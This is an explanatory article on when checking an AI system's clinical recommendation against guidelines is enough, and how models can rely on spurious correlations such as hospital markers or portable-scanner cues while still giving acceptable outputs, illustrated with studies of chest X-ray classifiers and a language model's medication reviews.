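# Judging AI recommendations by their outputs: when it is reliable and when it misses spurious correlations

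## What does it mean to judge an AI recommendation by its output?

Judging an AI recommendation by its output means comparing it with standards the reviewer already holds, without considering how the system reached it. For example, a family doctor in England might describe an adult patient with mild pneumonia, caught outside hospital, and no allergies to an AI system, which suggests amoxicillin, 500 mg three times a day for five days. The doctor then checks *Community-acquired pneumonia (adults presenting to primary care)*, a summary of treatment guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), England's guideline body. It lists the same drug, dose and course length as the first choice for low-severity disease, so the suggestion passes. The doctor can make this check without knowing anything about the computation behind the suggestion.

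A recommendation is any output that points a person towards a decision about a particular case, such as a drug to prescribe, a job candidate to interview or a loan to refuse. Criteria are the standards the reviewer applies to it. They can come from a guideline, a dosing rule, a lending policy or a rubric (a written list of criteria, often with points, for grading an answer). Output-level evaluation means comparing the recommendation with the criteria. The process is what the model computed between input and output, including which details of the case changed the result. If the patient's postcode had led the model to recommend amoxicillin, that would be part of the process, and the doctor's check would have missed it.

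Criteria often permit more than one output for a case, and the set of permitted outputs is the case's acceptable range. For example, NICE lists both doxycycline and clarithromycin for a patient with a penicillin allergy and low-severity pneumonia. The full guideline, NICE's *Pneumonia* (2025), states that applying its recommendations is not mandatory and that professionals remain responsible for their decisions. A suggestion outside the acceptable range is therefore a reason to pause and examine it, but a good doctor will sometimes agree with it.

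Checks like this one are now part of ordinary practice. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly active users of OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinicians' questions with AI, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that a third of physicians' queries concerned treatment and management, and that about 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics. The surgeons' figure matters for judging outputs because a surgeon asking about a psychiatric drug may not know the criteria from memory and would then have to look them up.

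Some doctors will also ask the AI for the standard they check its recommendation against. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), nearly 40% of respondents used AI to summarise research and standards of care. If one system supplies both the recommendation and the standard, the check is no longer independent. The doctor also can't count on the system to name the right guideline. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) drew 32,155 recommendations from clinical guidelines and tested language models on them in simulated conversations. The models correctly detected 71.1% to 89.6% of the recommendations, but gave the right guideline title for only 3.6% to 29.7%.

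The distinction between output and process has some legal weight in the United States. In 2016, Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it interprets this exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One condition, quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the software must be intended to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations. "Basis" can mean several things. A link to the NICE guideline gives the doctor a basis for prescribing amoxicillin, but it doesn't show which details of the case influenced the model's recommendation.

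### How a model picks up a bad reason

Developers mostly train these systems on labelled examples, such as X-rays marked "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", rather than writing medical rules into them. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs match the labels more often, and the model can come to rely on any feature that improves the match. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but no better than guessing once the shapes moved, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Either feature was enough to match the training labels, so training did not require it to learn shape.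 Language models learn largely by predicting the next piece of text, which serves as the label, so they can also come to rely on unintended features.

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not a reason the reviewer would accept. When the model uses such a pattern to produce its outputs, the pattern is a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) criticizes researchers' loose use of both terms. A spurious correlation can be strong and real. Cows do stand on grass in most photographs, so a model that detects grass will usually be right about the cow. The survey points out that even a perfect correlation can be spurious.

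Whether a reason is acceptable also depends on the question. It is sensible to consider a patient's age when estimating their risk of dying from pneumonia, but age is a poor substitute for looking at the lungs when diagnosing it.

Sometimes the answers in the training data are wrong. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist quoted in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, gives the example of a dataset in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on that data could learn to associate being female with a lower risk. It would look accurate when tested against the same records.

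### Risk scores, image classifiers and language models

How much a reviewer can do with a single output depends on the kind of system that produced it.

A risk score turns facts about a patient into a probability. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a surgical calculator that predicts death and complications from 21 facts known before the operation. Its developers built it from the records of 1,414,006 patients at 393 hospitals. The records show who died, so the developers could compare predictions with outcomes. A surgeon can't check the score this way with one patient, because a predicted 4% risk of death could still be right if the patient dies. A score becomes a recommendation only when a hospital attaches an action to it, such as an alert above some threshold.

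Image classifiers assign a category to a picture. Often no later event shows whether the category was right, so the model is judged against experts' labels. For one model that reads photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, Abou Mrad and colleagues report 128,175 graded training images and a reference standard set by the majority of at least seven ophthalmologists. A radiologist can also look at the same scan and form an opinion before reading the model's output, which the surgeon with the risk score cannot do. Radiology accounted for 1,230 of the 1,614 FDA authorisations of AI-enabled devices that Alshahrani (2026) counted up to June 2026 in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. These authorisations permit sale and don't measure how much hospitals use the products.

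Language models write advice in sentences, as with the amoxicillin suggestion, so there is no single correct text to compare it with. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, the standard for open-ended text is clinical review, in which clinicians read each output against the source evidence and decide whether it is correct, complete and safe. That takes time, and one vendor's system alone drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. Developers have responded with AI judges, which are models that grade another model's output against stated criteria, usually a rubric written by clinicians. AI judges also evaluate outputs, but they are faster than clinicians and have their own blind spots.

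### Reviewing one output and validating a system

"Checking" can mean reviewing one output or validating a whole system. The doctor with the guideline is reviewing one output, which can establish that this prescription is acceptable for this patient but not how often the system is wrong. A developer or hospital validates the system by running it on many cases with known answers or outcomes and counting how often it is right. (Engineers also use "validation" in a different sense, for the data they tune a model on.) This gives an error rate, but doesn't show whether the system is wrong about this patient.

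Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, did both with a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They first compared its recommendations with the original doctors' decisions for 6,928 past patients and found the system better overall, though significantly worse in complex cases. Then they gave its advice to 228 critical care physicians in six complex decisions. Physicians who always followed the recommendations would have chosen the best treatment 31.8% of the time. Those who saw the recommendations in their simplest form, and were free to reject them, chose it 56.3% of the time. The system's good average had hidden its weakness in complex cases, and physicians looking at individual cases corrected some of its mistakes. The researchers deliberately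 picked hard cases, so neither percentage describes routine care.

Some failures never reach a reviewer. The Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score used at more than half of US hospitals, missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, according to figures cited in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). A nurse can judge each alert carefully and still learn nothing about the patients who had no alert. Those misses can be found only by counting over many patients, including those with no alert.

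Validation also has a weakness, because its result depends on where the test cases come from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above one without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospital systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

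The network was probably using the hospital an image came from to predict pneumonia. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could certainly have learned to do this, since another that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital got 99.95% of the NIH images right. They could not rule out the influence of other differences between the sites. But when they resampled the training data to make pneumonia ten times more common at one hospital than at the other, scores rose on images from those two hospitals but not on images from Indiana. Testing only on images from the training hospitals would therefore have made a network that relied on the hospital look more accurate than it would be elsewhere.

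There is little public evidence that anyone has checked whether the AI systems on the market help patients, though a doctor might assume that someone has. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trials of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025 and found 34 with a registered trial and 3 evaluated on outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission. The evidence for most devices comes from retrospective tests of accuracy, which are a narrower form of validation than many clinicians probably have in mind.

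### Three ways a recommendation can go wrong

An output can breach the criteria, as when a model suggests amoxicillin for a patient whose record notes a penicillin allergy. A doctor who compares the suggestion with the record and the guideline will catch this error, however the model arrived at it. But such errors can be easy to overlook in a long answer. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* describes an older test in which a third of a chatbot's cancer treatment recommendations departed at least partly from the US guidelines, with the wrong parts mixed into otherwise accurate text.

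An output can also meet the criteria for a bad reason. An X-ray classifier might base a correct report of pneumonia on the fact that the image came from a portable machine, which hospitals tend to use for the sickest patients. That patient gets the right diagnosis and treatment, but the classifier could wrongly report pneumonia in a patient with clear lungs and a portable scan, or miss early pneumonia in one who walked into the X-ray department. The same review describes lung-image models from the COVID-19 pandemic that had relied on portable scans, chest drains and even the fonts of text printed on the image.

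Finally, the criteria may permit several outputs, and the model may choose among them for a bad reason. Suppose two patients have a penicillin allergy and the same mild pneumonia, and the model suggests doxycycline for the one with private insurance and clarithromycin for the one without. NICE names considerations that could justify a difference, such as local resistance, recent antibiotic use and earlier laboratory results, but insurance is not one of them. Yet each prescription is fine when judged on its own. Unlike the patient whose pneumonia the classifier got right by luck, these patients may already be worse off, if the other drug would have suited them better.

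Experiments have found this pattern, though how common it is now depends on the model and the test. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises work by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that varied the patient's social and demographic details but kept the clinical facts the same. The models recommended advanced imaging significantly more often for patients described as high-income. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), adding a demographic phrase to unchanged clinical facts altered 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%). The phrases were deliberately artificial and the models varied widely, so this figure is a stress-test result and does not estimate how often answers would change in a clinic.

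In opioid prescribing after surgery, however, *Beyond Binary Audits* (Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard, 2026) found only small demographic differences in dose in nearly every set-up once the researchers had added clinical risk factors to the cases. The models' recommendations did change with the options they were offered. Offered a one-week or a four-week supply, GPT-5.4 agreed with the expert's choice, always one week, in 86% of cases. When the researchers added a two-week option and a "none of the above" to the same cases, agreement fell to 59%. Adding passages from pain-management guidelines reduced the average drop in agreement across the four models from 21 percentage points to 14. A doctor who reads one of those two-week prescriptions sees a moderate dose for a patient in pain, and cannot tell from it that a shorter list of options might have produced a smaller one.

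## When is checking an output against criteria enough?

Checking the output is enough when the criteria determine what is acceptable in that case and the reviewer applies them correctly to true facts. For example, whether five days of amoxicillin is acceptable for mild pneumonia depends on the patient, the prescription and the guideline, not on how the model arrived at it. Even if the model relied on the patient's postcode, this patient would still have the right drug, though the next patient might be at risk.

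The check also has practical advantages. A fluent but false explanation can't mislead a doctor who never relies on it. The same check also works on advice from a colleague or from next year's version of the software.

Checking an output against criteria is enough only when the criteria are about the case and the output. Some rules are about the reasons for a decision. Suppose a company forbids rejecting applicants because of their age. A recruiter could compare a rejection with the job requirements and find it defensible, but the model may still have rejected the applicant because of age.

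Even when the criteria ignore the reasons behind a recommendation, checking the output against them is enough only if four conditions hold. The criteria must be sufficient to decide the case, and the reviewer must know the facts from a source other than the AI. The reviewer must be able to tell from the output everything that matters, including whether it omits something it should contain. The reviewer must also apply the criteria without relying on the AI's recommendation.

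### What each condition requires

Checking an output against criteria is enough when the criteria settle the answer, as they do in dose arithmetic. If a rule sets a dose at 15 mg per kilogram, a child who weighs 20 kg should get 300 mg. Abou Mrad and colleagues count dose arithmetic among the outputs that a preset rule can check without interpretation. Rules with several parts also work if the reviewer applies every part. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested a language model on patients' records in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*. In one case, the model recommended a lower dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, for a 68-year-old man because of a blood test of his kidney function. For the lower dose, the guidelines also require the patient to be over 80 or to weigh less than 60 kg. A reviewer who knew the full rule and the man's weight could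 judge the advice without knowing why the model gave it.

Checking an output against criteria is probably not enough when an AI system ranks patients. Suppose a pharmacist has time for 20 medication reviews this month, and the system ranks 200 patients by need. The pharmacist might be able to use a guideline to confirm that everyone in the top 20 qualifies for a review, but probably not that the 20th patient should come before the 21st. Many orderings would meet the guideline, so the factors the model used to choose among them would determine who gets an appointment.

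Written criteria can also leave more room for interpretation than they seem to. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts. They reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. Any of them working alone could easily have mistaken their own reading of the guidelines for the only one.

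Normand and colleagues found that a clinician agreed with some prescribing safety indicators more than others. These indicators are rules that pick out risky prescribing in patients' records, and the clinician judged whether the patients picked out needed a change. The clinician agreed in all 15 cases involving either of two listed contraindications: diltiazem or verapamil for a patient with heart failure, and an anti-inflammatory painkiller for one with a peptic ulcer. Agreement fell to 5 of 10 cases where a patient took methotrexate, an immune-suppressing drug, without the recommended liver tests. The numbers are small, but a missing test plausibly leaves more room for judgement than a forbidden combination.

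When a contraindication is listed, the reviewer can also usually get the facts independently of the AI. A doctor who sees a recommendation for verapamil can look in the record for heart failure, or examine the patient. Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, define a check as a comparison of information from two or more different sources. By that definition, comparing an AI's recommendation with the same AI's summary of the record isn't a check. If the summary leaves out the heart failure, the two will agree.

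A prognosis, such as the surgical risk score, doesn't meet this condition, because the outcome it predicts hasn't happened yet. The FDA's legal test for reviewing the basis of a recommendation is easier to meet. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the agency recommends that developers describe the inputs, the general method and the validation results. A doctor could read all of this and still be unable to tell whether the score is right for this patient.

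Sometimes the record misleads both the reviewer and the model. In the study by Normand and colleagues, the model recommended urgently starting insulin for a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes who had no insulin prescription on record. The clinician knew that people with type 1 diabetes need insulin and realised that she must already be getting it, probably through a hospital-supplied pump. Medical knowledge isn't always enough to fill such a gap. A 95-year-old man appeared to be taking two blood pressure drugs of the same type, and only a typed annotation explained that one was a substitute while the other was out of stock. Without the annotation, a careful reviewer could have made the same mistake as the model.

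A simple prescription most easily meets the requirement that the output show everything of consequence, because it states the drug, dose, frequency and length of course. The requirement is harder to meet with a summary of a consultation. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of an AI scribe, a system that drafts such summaries, leaving out the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. Every sentence in the note might be true, so a reviewer checking each one would find nothing to correct.

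AI judges have the same difficulty. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that, across eight designs, AI judges were little better than chance at telling an intact note from one with a fact removed. Instructions to check for completeness didn't solve this. Detection partly recovered only when each fact in the transcript was compared with the note. A human reviewer can similarly start from the case and list what a good answer must contain before reading the AI's answer.

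Relying on the suggestion is a familiar problem in hospitals, where a second person often checks a high-risk drug. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, describes a pharmacist who calculates a chemotherapy dose and prepares the syringe, and a nurse who then recalculates the dose from the order and compares the results. That check meets the condition. A colleague who holds up a syringe and says "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" spoils the check by supplying the expected answer. A doctor who reads "amoxicillin, 500 mg" before opening the guideline is in much the same position as the person shown the insulin.

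Pfeiffer and colleagues explain why this is harder to avoid in some tasks than in others. Someone can calculate a dose without knowing a colleague's result, write it down and only then compare the two. Comparing a label with a prescription can't be fully independent, because a person has to read one of them first. Judging whether a prescription makes sense for a patient draws on the reviewer's own knowledge. They call this a plausibility review and recommend doing it in a calm place without interruptions. Much of reviewing AI advice is this kind of work, in which a reasonable-sounding suggestion could easily steer the reviewer.

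Lack of time makes independent review harder. The FDA guidance transcribed by Innolitics does not count software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as software that professionals can independently review, because they are unlikely to have enough time. One of its examples is software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. The guidance also says that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself, increases in urgent situations.

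### How many breaches get through

Reviewers rarely meet all four conditions perfectly, so some of the outputs they accept will breach the criteria. Let b be the share of the AI's outputs that breach the criteria, c the share of those breaches that the reviewer catches, and s the share of sound outputs that the reviewer accepts. The chance that an accepted output breaches the criteria is then:

b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)s]

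The top of the fraction is the breaches that the reviewer accepts. The bottom is everything the reviewer accepts, sound or not.

Suppose the AI produces 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which breach the criteria, and the reviewer accepts 95% of the other 900, or 855. If the reviewer catches 90 of the breaches and accepts the other 10, about 1.2% of the 865 accepted recommendations breach the criteria. If the reviewer catches only 50, the share rises to about 5.5% of 905.

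Being stricter doesn't help unless it catches more breaches. If the first reviewer began rejecting half of the sound recommendations and still caught 90 breaches, 10 of the 460 accepted outputs (2.2%) would be breaches. The reviewer would accept as many breaches as before and reject 405 more sound recommendations.

It is hard to know what catch rate to assume, because the rates in the studies ISMP lists vary widely. ISMP cites studies in which independent double checks detected up to 95% of errors, and calculates that such a check would reduce an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. In one simulation, nurses using a checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors, and 80% when the checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identifiers. In another, two nurses checking together found every wrong vial but only 33% of the wrong doses. Pfeiffer and colleagues suggest that nurses could find the wrong vial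 by comparing labels, but that finding the wrong dose took critical thinking.

Evidence from real wards is less encouraging than ISMP's best figure. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found insufficient evidence that double checking reduces errors or harm more than single checking. Patient Safety Solutions summarises work by Westbrook and colleagues in which mandatory double checks added no safety benefit. The nurses complied with the rule but almost never checked independently. None of this research involved AI, so we can't use it to estimate c for a doctor reviewing a model's advice, but it is a reason not to assume 90%.

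A single catch rate can also hide breaches that the reviewer has almost no chance of catching. ISMP notes that a second person rarely repeats a random slip, such as a miscalculation, but can easily repeat a mistake caused by a confusing label. A wrong entry in a patient's record could likewise mislead both a model and its reviewer. If wrong entries caused 40 of the 100 breaches, and the reviewer caught none of those and 90% of the other 60, then 46 breaches would get through and make up 5.1% of accepted outputs.

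All these percentages concern breaches, and the formula doesn't account for the reasons behind a recommendation. The result would be 1.2% whether 300 of the 855 sound recommendations the reviewer accepted depended on patients' postcodes or none did.

### A clinician reviews an AI's medication advice

Normand and colleagues tested output review on real patients' records, with access to those of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. The system they tested was gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It had no access to guidelines or drug references. It read a patient's record and listed medication problems, the evidence for each, and an intervention such as stopping a drug.

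The researchers selected 300 patients and excluded 23 because of poor data, leaving 277. They deliberately included many complicated cases, such as patients whose prescriptions had triggered a safety indicator, so the results don't describe an average patient. One experienced clinician reviewed each record alongside the model's output. The researchers had hoped to use past decisions as the standard, but they couldn't use the coded records for this because medication changed within three months after 30.8% of reviews coded as finding a problem and 30.2% of those coded as finding none.

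The clinician's marks covered three levels:

| Level | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did the model flag a patient who had a problem? | Yes for all 206 such patients; it also flagged 12 of the 71 without one |
| 2 | If so, did it identify the problems correctly? | Fully for 121 of the 206, partly for 85 |
| 3 | If so, was the intervention right? | Fully for 71 of the 121, partly for 46, wrong for 4 |

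The model correctly judged whether a patient had a problem 95.7% of the time, but its whole output was correct for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). These were the 71 patients whose outputs passed every level and the 59 it correctly left alone. Measured accuracy therefore depends heavily on what the reviewer checks. If anything less than a fully correct output counts as a breach, b is 53% in this sample. With the reviewer who catches 90% of breaches and accepts 95% of sound outputs, about 11% of accepted outputs would then be breaches, compared with 1.2% in the earlier example.

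The researchers examined the outputs that had gone wrong and counted 178 failures in 148 patients:

| Cause assigned by the researchers | Failures |
|---|---|
| Overconfidence when the facts were uncertain | 51 |
| Following standard guidance without adjusting for the patient | 49 |
| Misunderstanding how care is delivered in practice | 30 |
| Factual errors, such as inventing a drug's ingredients | 25 |
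| Unsafe steps towards a sensible goal | 23 |

Only 14% of the failures were factual errors, such as the model repeatedly getting the contents of Monomil XL, a heart drug, wrong. A reviewer with a drug reference could quickly catch that. It is harder for a reviewer to use a guideline to catch the model following standard guidance too closely. A frail 80-year-old woman with heart and kidney disease had stopped aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs nine months earlier, and the model recommended restarting all four. The clinician thought this might be right for a younger, more robust patient, but regarded stopping the drugs as appropriate end-of-life planning for her. Another patient took ramipril as a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet because no single tablet contains 3.75 mg, and the model recommended stopping the smaller one as a duplicate.

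Some of these failures may be partly due to the prompt. It required decisive action and allowed referral to a specialist only if the model also stated what needed to happen. The clinician later faulted the model for recommending that a patient pause methotrexate without first consulting the specialist. The researchers acknowledge that the prompt may have contributed to overconfidence. But the prompt can't explain the ramipril mistake, because it included the information that doctors commonly combine tablets to reach a dose.

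An experienced clinician judged that most of the failures would have done little damage if someone had followed the advice without further review: 48.3% would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. The one potentially severe failure was an instruction to stop verapamil immediately without finding out why the patient was taking it. Medication reviews mostly concern long-term treatment, so the same kinds of failure could be more dangerous in an emergency department.

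The review showed whether one clinician judged an output acceptable, given what was in the record. It revealed the problem with the ramipril tablets, which no exam-style benchmark would have revealed. But the clinician saw the same coded record as the model, without the doctors' free-text notes or complete hospital records, and so could not always know what the patient was taking or wanted. A second clinician did not mark the same cases, so the review does not measure how often experts would have disagreed.

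The clinician also saw the model's answer before giving a verdict, which breaks the condition against leaning on the suggestion. The researchers tried to estimate the effect by running the model ten times on each patient. They calculated that its yes-or-no answers were consistent enough to support an accuracy of 87.8%, and attributed at least the remaining 7.9 percentage points to the model's influence on the clinician. This calculation is unreliable because accuracy can exceed consistency without any such influence. For example, a model that correctly flags a patient in 80% of runs is right 80% of the time, but any two of its runs agree only 68% of the time.

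More troublingly, the clinician agreed with the model about all 59 patients it had left unflagged, yet in repeated runs, patients it had initially left unflagged stayed that way only 62.9% of the time. The later flags may have been false alarms, as the researchers suggest, or the clinician may have been too ready to accept that nothing was wrong. A second clinician who had not seen the model's answers could have helped settle which explanation was right.

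The review provided even less evidence about the model's process. The researchers inferred "overconfidence" from a pattern in the model's outputs, without examining its computation. They also looked for causes only where something had gone wrong. If the model had reached some of its 130 fully correct outputs through a shortcut, those cases would have received full marks and no further attention.

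The researchers ran one test that bears on how the model reaches its outputs. They made three versions of each patient's record, identical except for a line stating that the patient was White, Asian or Black, and ran the model three times on each. An AI judge scored the outputs from 0 to 1 against lists of problems and interventions derived from the clinician's marks. The average scores were 0.472 for White, 0.474 for Asian and 0.471 for Black patients, and did not differ significantly.

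This is good evidence that stating a patient's ethnicity did not make the model less accurate on average. It is weaker evidence that the recommendations stayed the same, because the researchers compared average scores rather than the advice each patient received. The averages could have been equal even if the added line had improved the advice for some Black patients and worsened it for others. Three runs are also too few to show whether ethnicity affected the advice for any one patient, since scores for an identical record differed by 0.554 on average between the best and worst of ten runs. The clinician's review couldn't detect such changes either, because the clinician had marked only one version of each patient. A recommendation that changed with the patient's ethnicity but was acceptable each time would have passed.

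## How can a model rely on a spurious correlation and still give acceptable outputs?

A model can rely on a spurious correlation and still give acceptable outputs if the correlation and the legitimate reason lead to the same output in nearly every case it is given. For example, the X-ray classifier described earlier relies on whether a scan is portable. Its reports will almost always be right in a hospital that uses portable machines almost only for patients with pneumonia.

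Training adjusts the network's internal numbers only according to how well its predictions match the labels. A correct prediction therefore scores the same whether it is based on the lungs or on the text that a portable machine prints on the image.

A very simple classifier shows how exact this tie can be. Let L be 1 if the lungs show pneumonia and 0 if they don't. Let S be 1 if the scan came from a portable machine and 0 if it came from a fixed one. The classifier computes:

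score = aL + bS

Training sets a and b. Suppose every training patient with pneumonia had a portable scan and nobody else did. L and S are then always equal, so the score is (a + b)L, and any a and b that add up to 1 match every label. Training could end with a = 1 and b = 0, which uses only the lungs, with a = 0 and b = 1, which uses only the machine, or with a = b = 0.5, which uses both. For a patient with clear lungs and a portable scan, these three classifiers give scores of 0, 1 and 0.5, but the training data contain no such patient.

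When a shortcut and the legitimate reason predict the labels equally well, which one the model relies on depends on other things, such as which feature the network's design makes easier to detect and the random values its internal numbers start with. Sometimes the shortcut predicts the labels better than the legitimate reason does. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs didn't show, in which case the most accurate model on that data would have to use the ink. But a classifier meant to help with diagnosis will see many lesions before any doctor has marked them.

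### Why ambiguous cases cannot reveal a shortcut

A case is ambiguous if the shortcut and the legitimate reason lead to the same output, as when a patient with pneumonia has a portable scan. A case is separating if they lead to different outputs, as when the patient has a portable scan but clear lungs.

Two classifiers are behaviourally identical on a set of cases if they give the same output for every case in it. A classifier that reads the lungs and one that detects the machine are behaviourally identical on the ambiguous cases, even though they work differently. Because the definition applies only to a particular set, two classifiers could agree about every patient a hospital has ever scanned and still disagree about the next one.

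Probability theory gives a precise account of what a reviewer learns from each output. Suppose the reviewer wants to know whether a classifier follows the lung rule (report pneumonia if the lungs show it) or the scanner rule (report pneumonia if the machine is portable). After seeing an output, the reviewer should update the odds like this:

new odds = old odds × P(output if lung rule) / P(output if scanner rule)

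The fraction is the likelihood ratio. In an ambiguous case, both rules predict the same output, so the ratio is 1 and even a thousand such cases leave the odds unchanged. The reviewer learns that the classifier is reliable on cases like these, but not which rule it follows.

Even if a classifier makes occasional random errors, ambiguous cases don't help a reviewer tell which rule it follows. If it follows its rule 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio in an ambiguous case is 0.95/0.95, which is still 1. In a separating case, an output that fits the lung rule has a ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19, and would move a reviewer from even odds to 19 to 1 in favour of that rule.

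A reviewer who sees only cases where a shortcut and the intended reasoning give the same answer therefore needs other evidence. Knowing how the developer gathered the training data can help the reviewer estimate how likely a shortcut is before seeing any outputs. In one experiment, researchers detected a shortcut from a model's internals without any labelled cases where the two give different answers.

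### A rule that scores 98% at one hospital and 60% at another

The table gives invented numbers for 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals. To keep the arithmetic simple, the lung rule is always right.

| Patient | Lung rule reports | Scanner rule reports | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, portable machine | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | 300 | 150 |
| Clear lungs, fixed machine | No pneumonia | No pneumonia | 680 | 450 |
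| Pneumonia, fixed machine | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | 8 | 150 |
| Clear lungs, portable machine | No pneumonia | Pneumonia | 12 | 250 |
| **Correct under the lung rule** | | | **1,000 (100%)** | **1,000 (100%)** |
| **Correct under the scanner rule** | | | **980 (98%)** | **600 (60%)** |

The two rules agree on 980 patients at the first hospital, so the scanner rule scores 98% there. At the second hospital, where doctors use portable machines for many patients without pneumonia, the two rules agree on only 600 patients, so the same scanner rule scores 60%. It misses 8 of the 308 patients with pneumonia at the first hospital (2.6%) and 150 of the 300 at the second (50%).

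A test at the first hospital could even lead the developer to choose the wrong classifier. A realistic classifier that judges by the lungs might be right 95% of the time at both hospitals. It would score below the scanner rule's 98% at the first hospital, but far above the scanner rule at the second.

A radiologist reviewing outputs at the first hospital would find 98% of them correct. The other 20 would probably look like the ordinary mistakes of a good system, and no single one would reveal the machine as the cause. However, someone who compared all 12 false alarms might notice that they all came from portable scans.

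### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Real classifiers have shown the same pattern. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH probably relied on which hospital an image came from, as described earlier. Its AUC was 0.931 on the two hospital systems combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. This gap is another sign of that reliance, because knowing the hospital helps to rank patients only when the images come from more than one hospital.

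The resampling experiment shows how large the effect could be. When 5% of the training patients at each hospital system had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and 0.641 on the Indiana images. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the exact size of the drop there is uncertain.

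To see how their separate network identified hospitals, the researchers made heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction. One influential feature was a metal token that technicians place near the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided each image into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

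Training at a single hospital might not have solved the problem either. A network distinguished portable scans taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with their colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked through the images.

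Reviewing outputs one at a time could not have exposed the hospital shortcut. A radiologist could judge from an X-ray whether the network was right about pneumonia, but a correct answer would look the same whether the network had relied on the lungs or the token.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers built classifiers from data that made shortcuts even easier to learn. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated a typical training set. It combined 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19, which other researchers had gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 X-rays from the NIH of patients without it. The positive and negative images came from separate collections, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

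The classifiers did well on new images from these collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler networks had the same problem. It persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, which makes it less likely that the Spanish cases were just harder to see.

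Heatmaps highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image, and sometimes the lungs. The researchers tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The classifier's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell to roughly 1/280 of their original value for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. These figures come from one pair of images, so they don't measure the average effect of a marker, but changes that large are hard to explain unless the classifier relied on the markers, which have no medical meaning.

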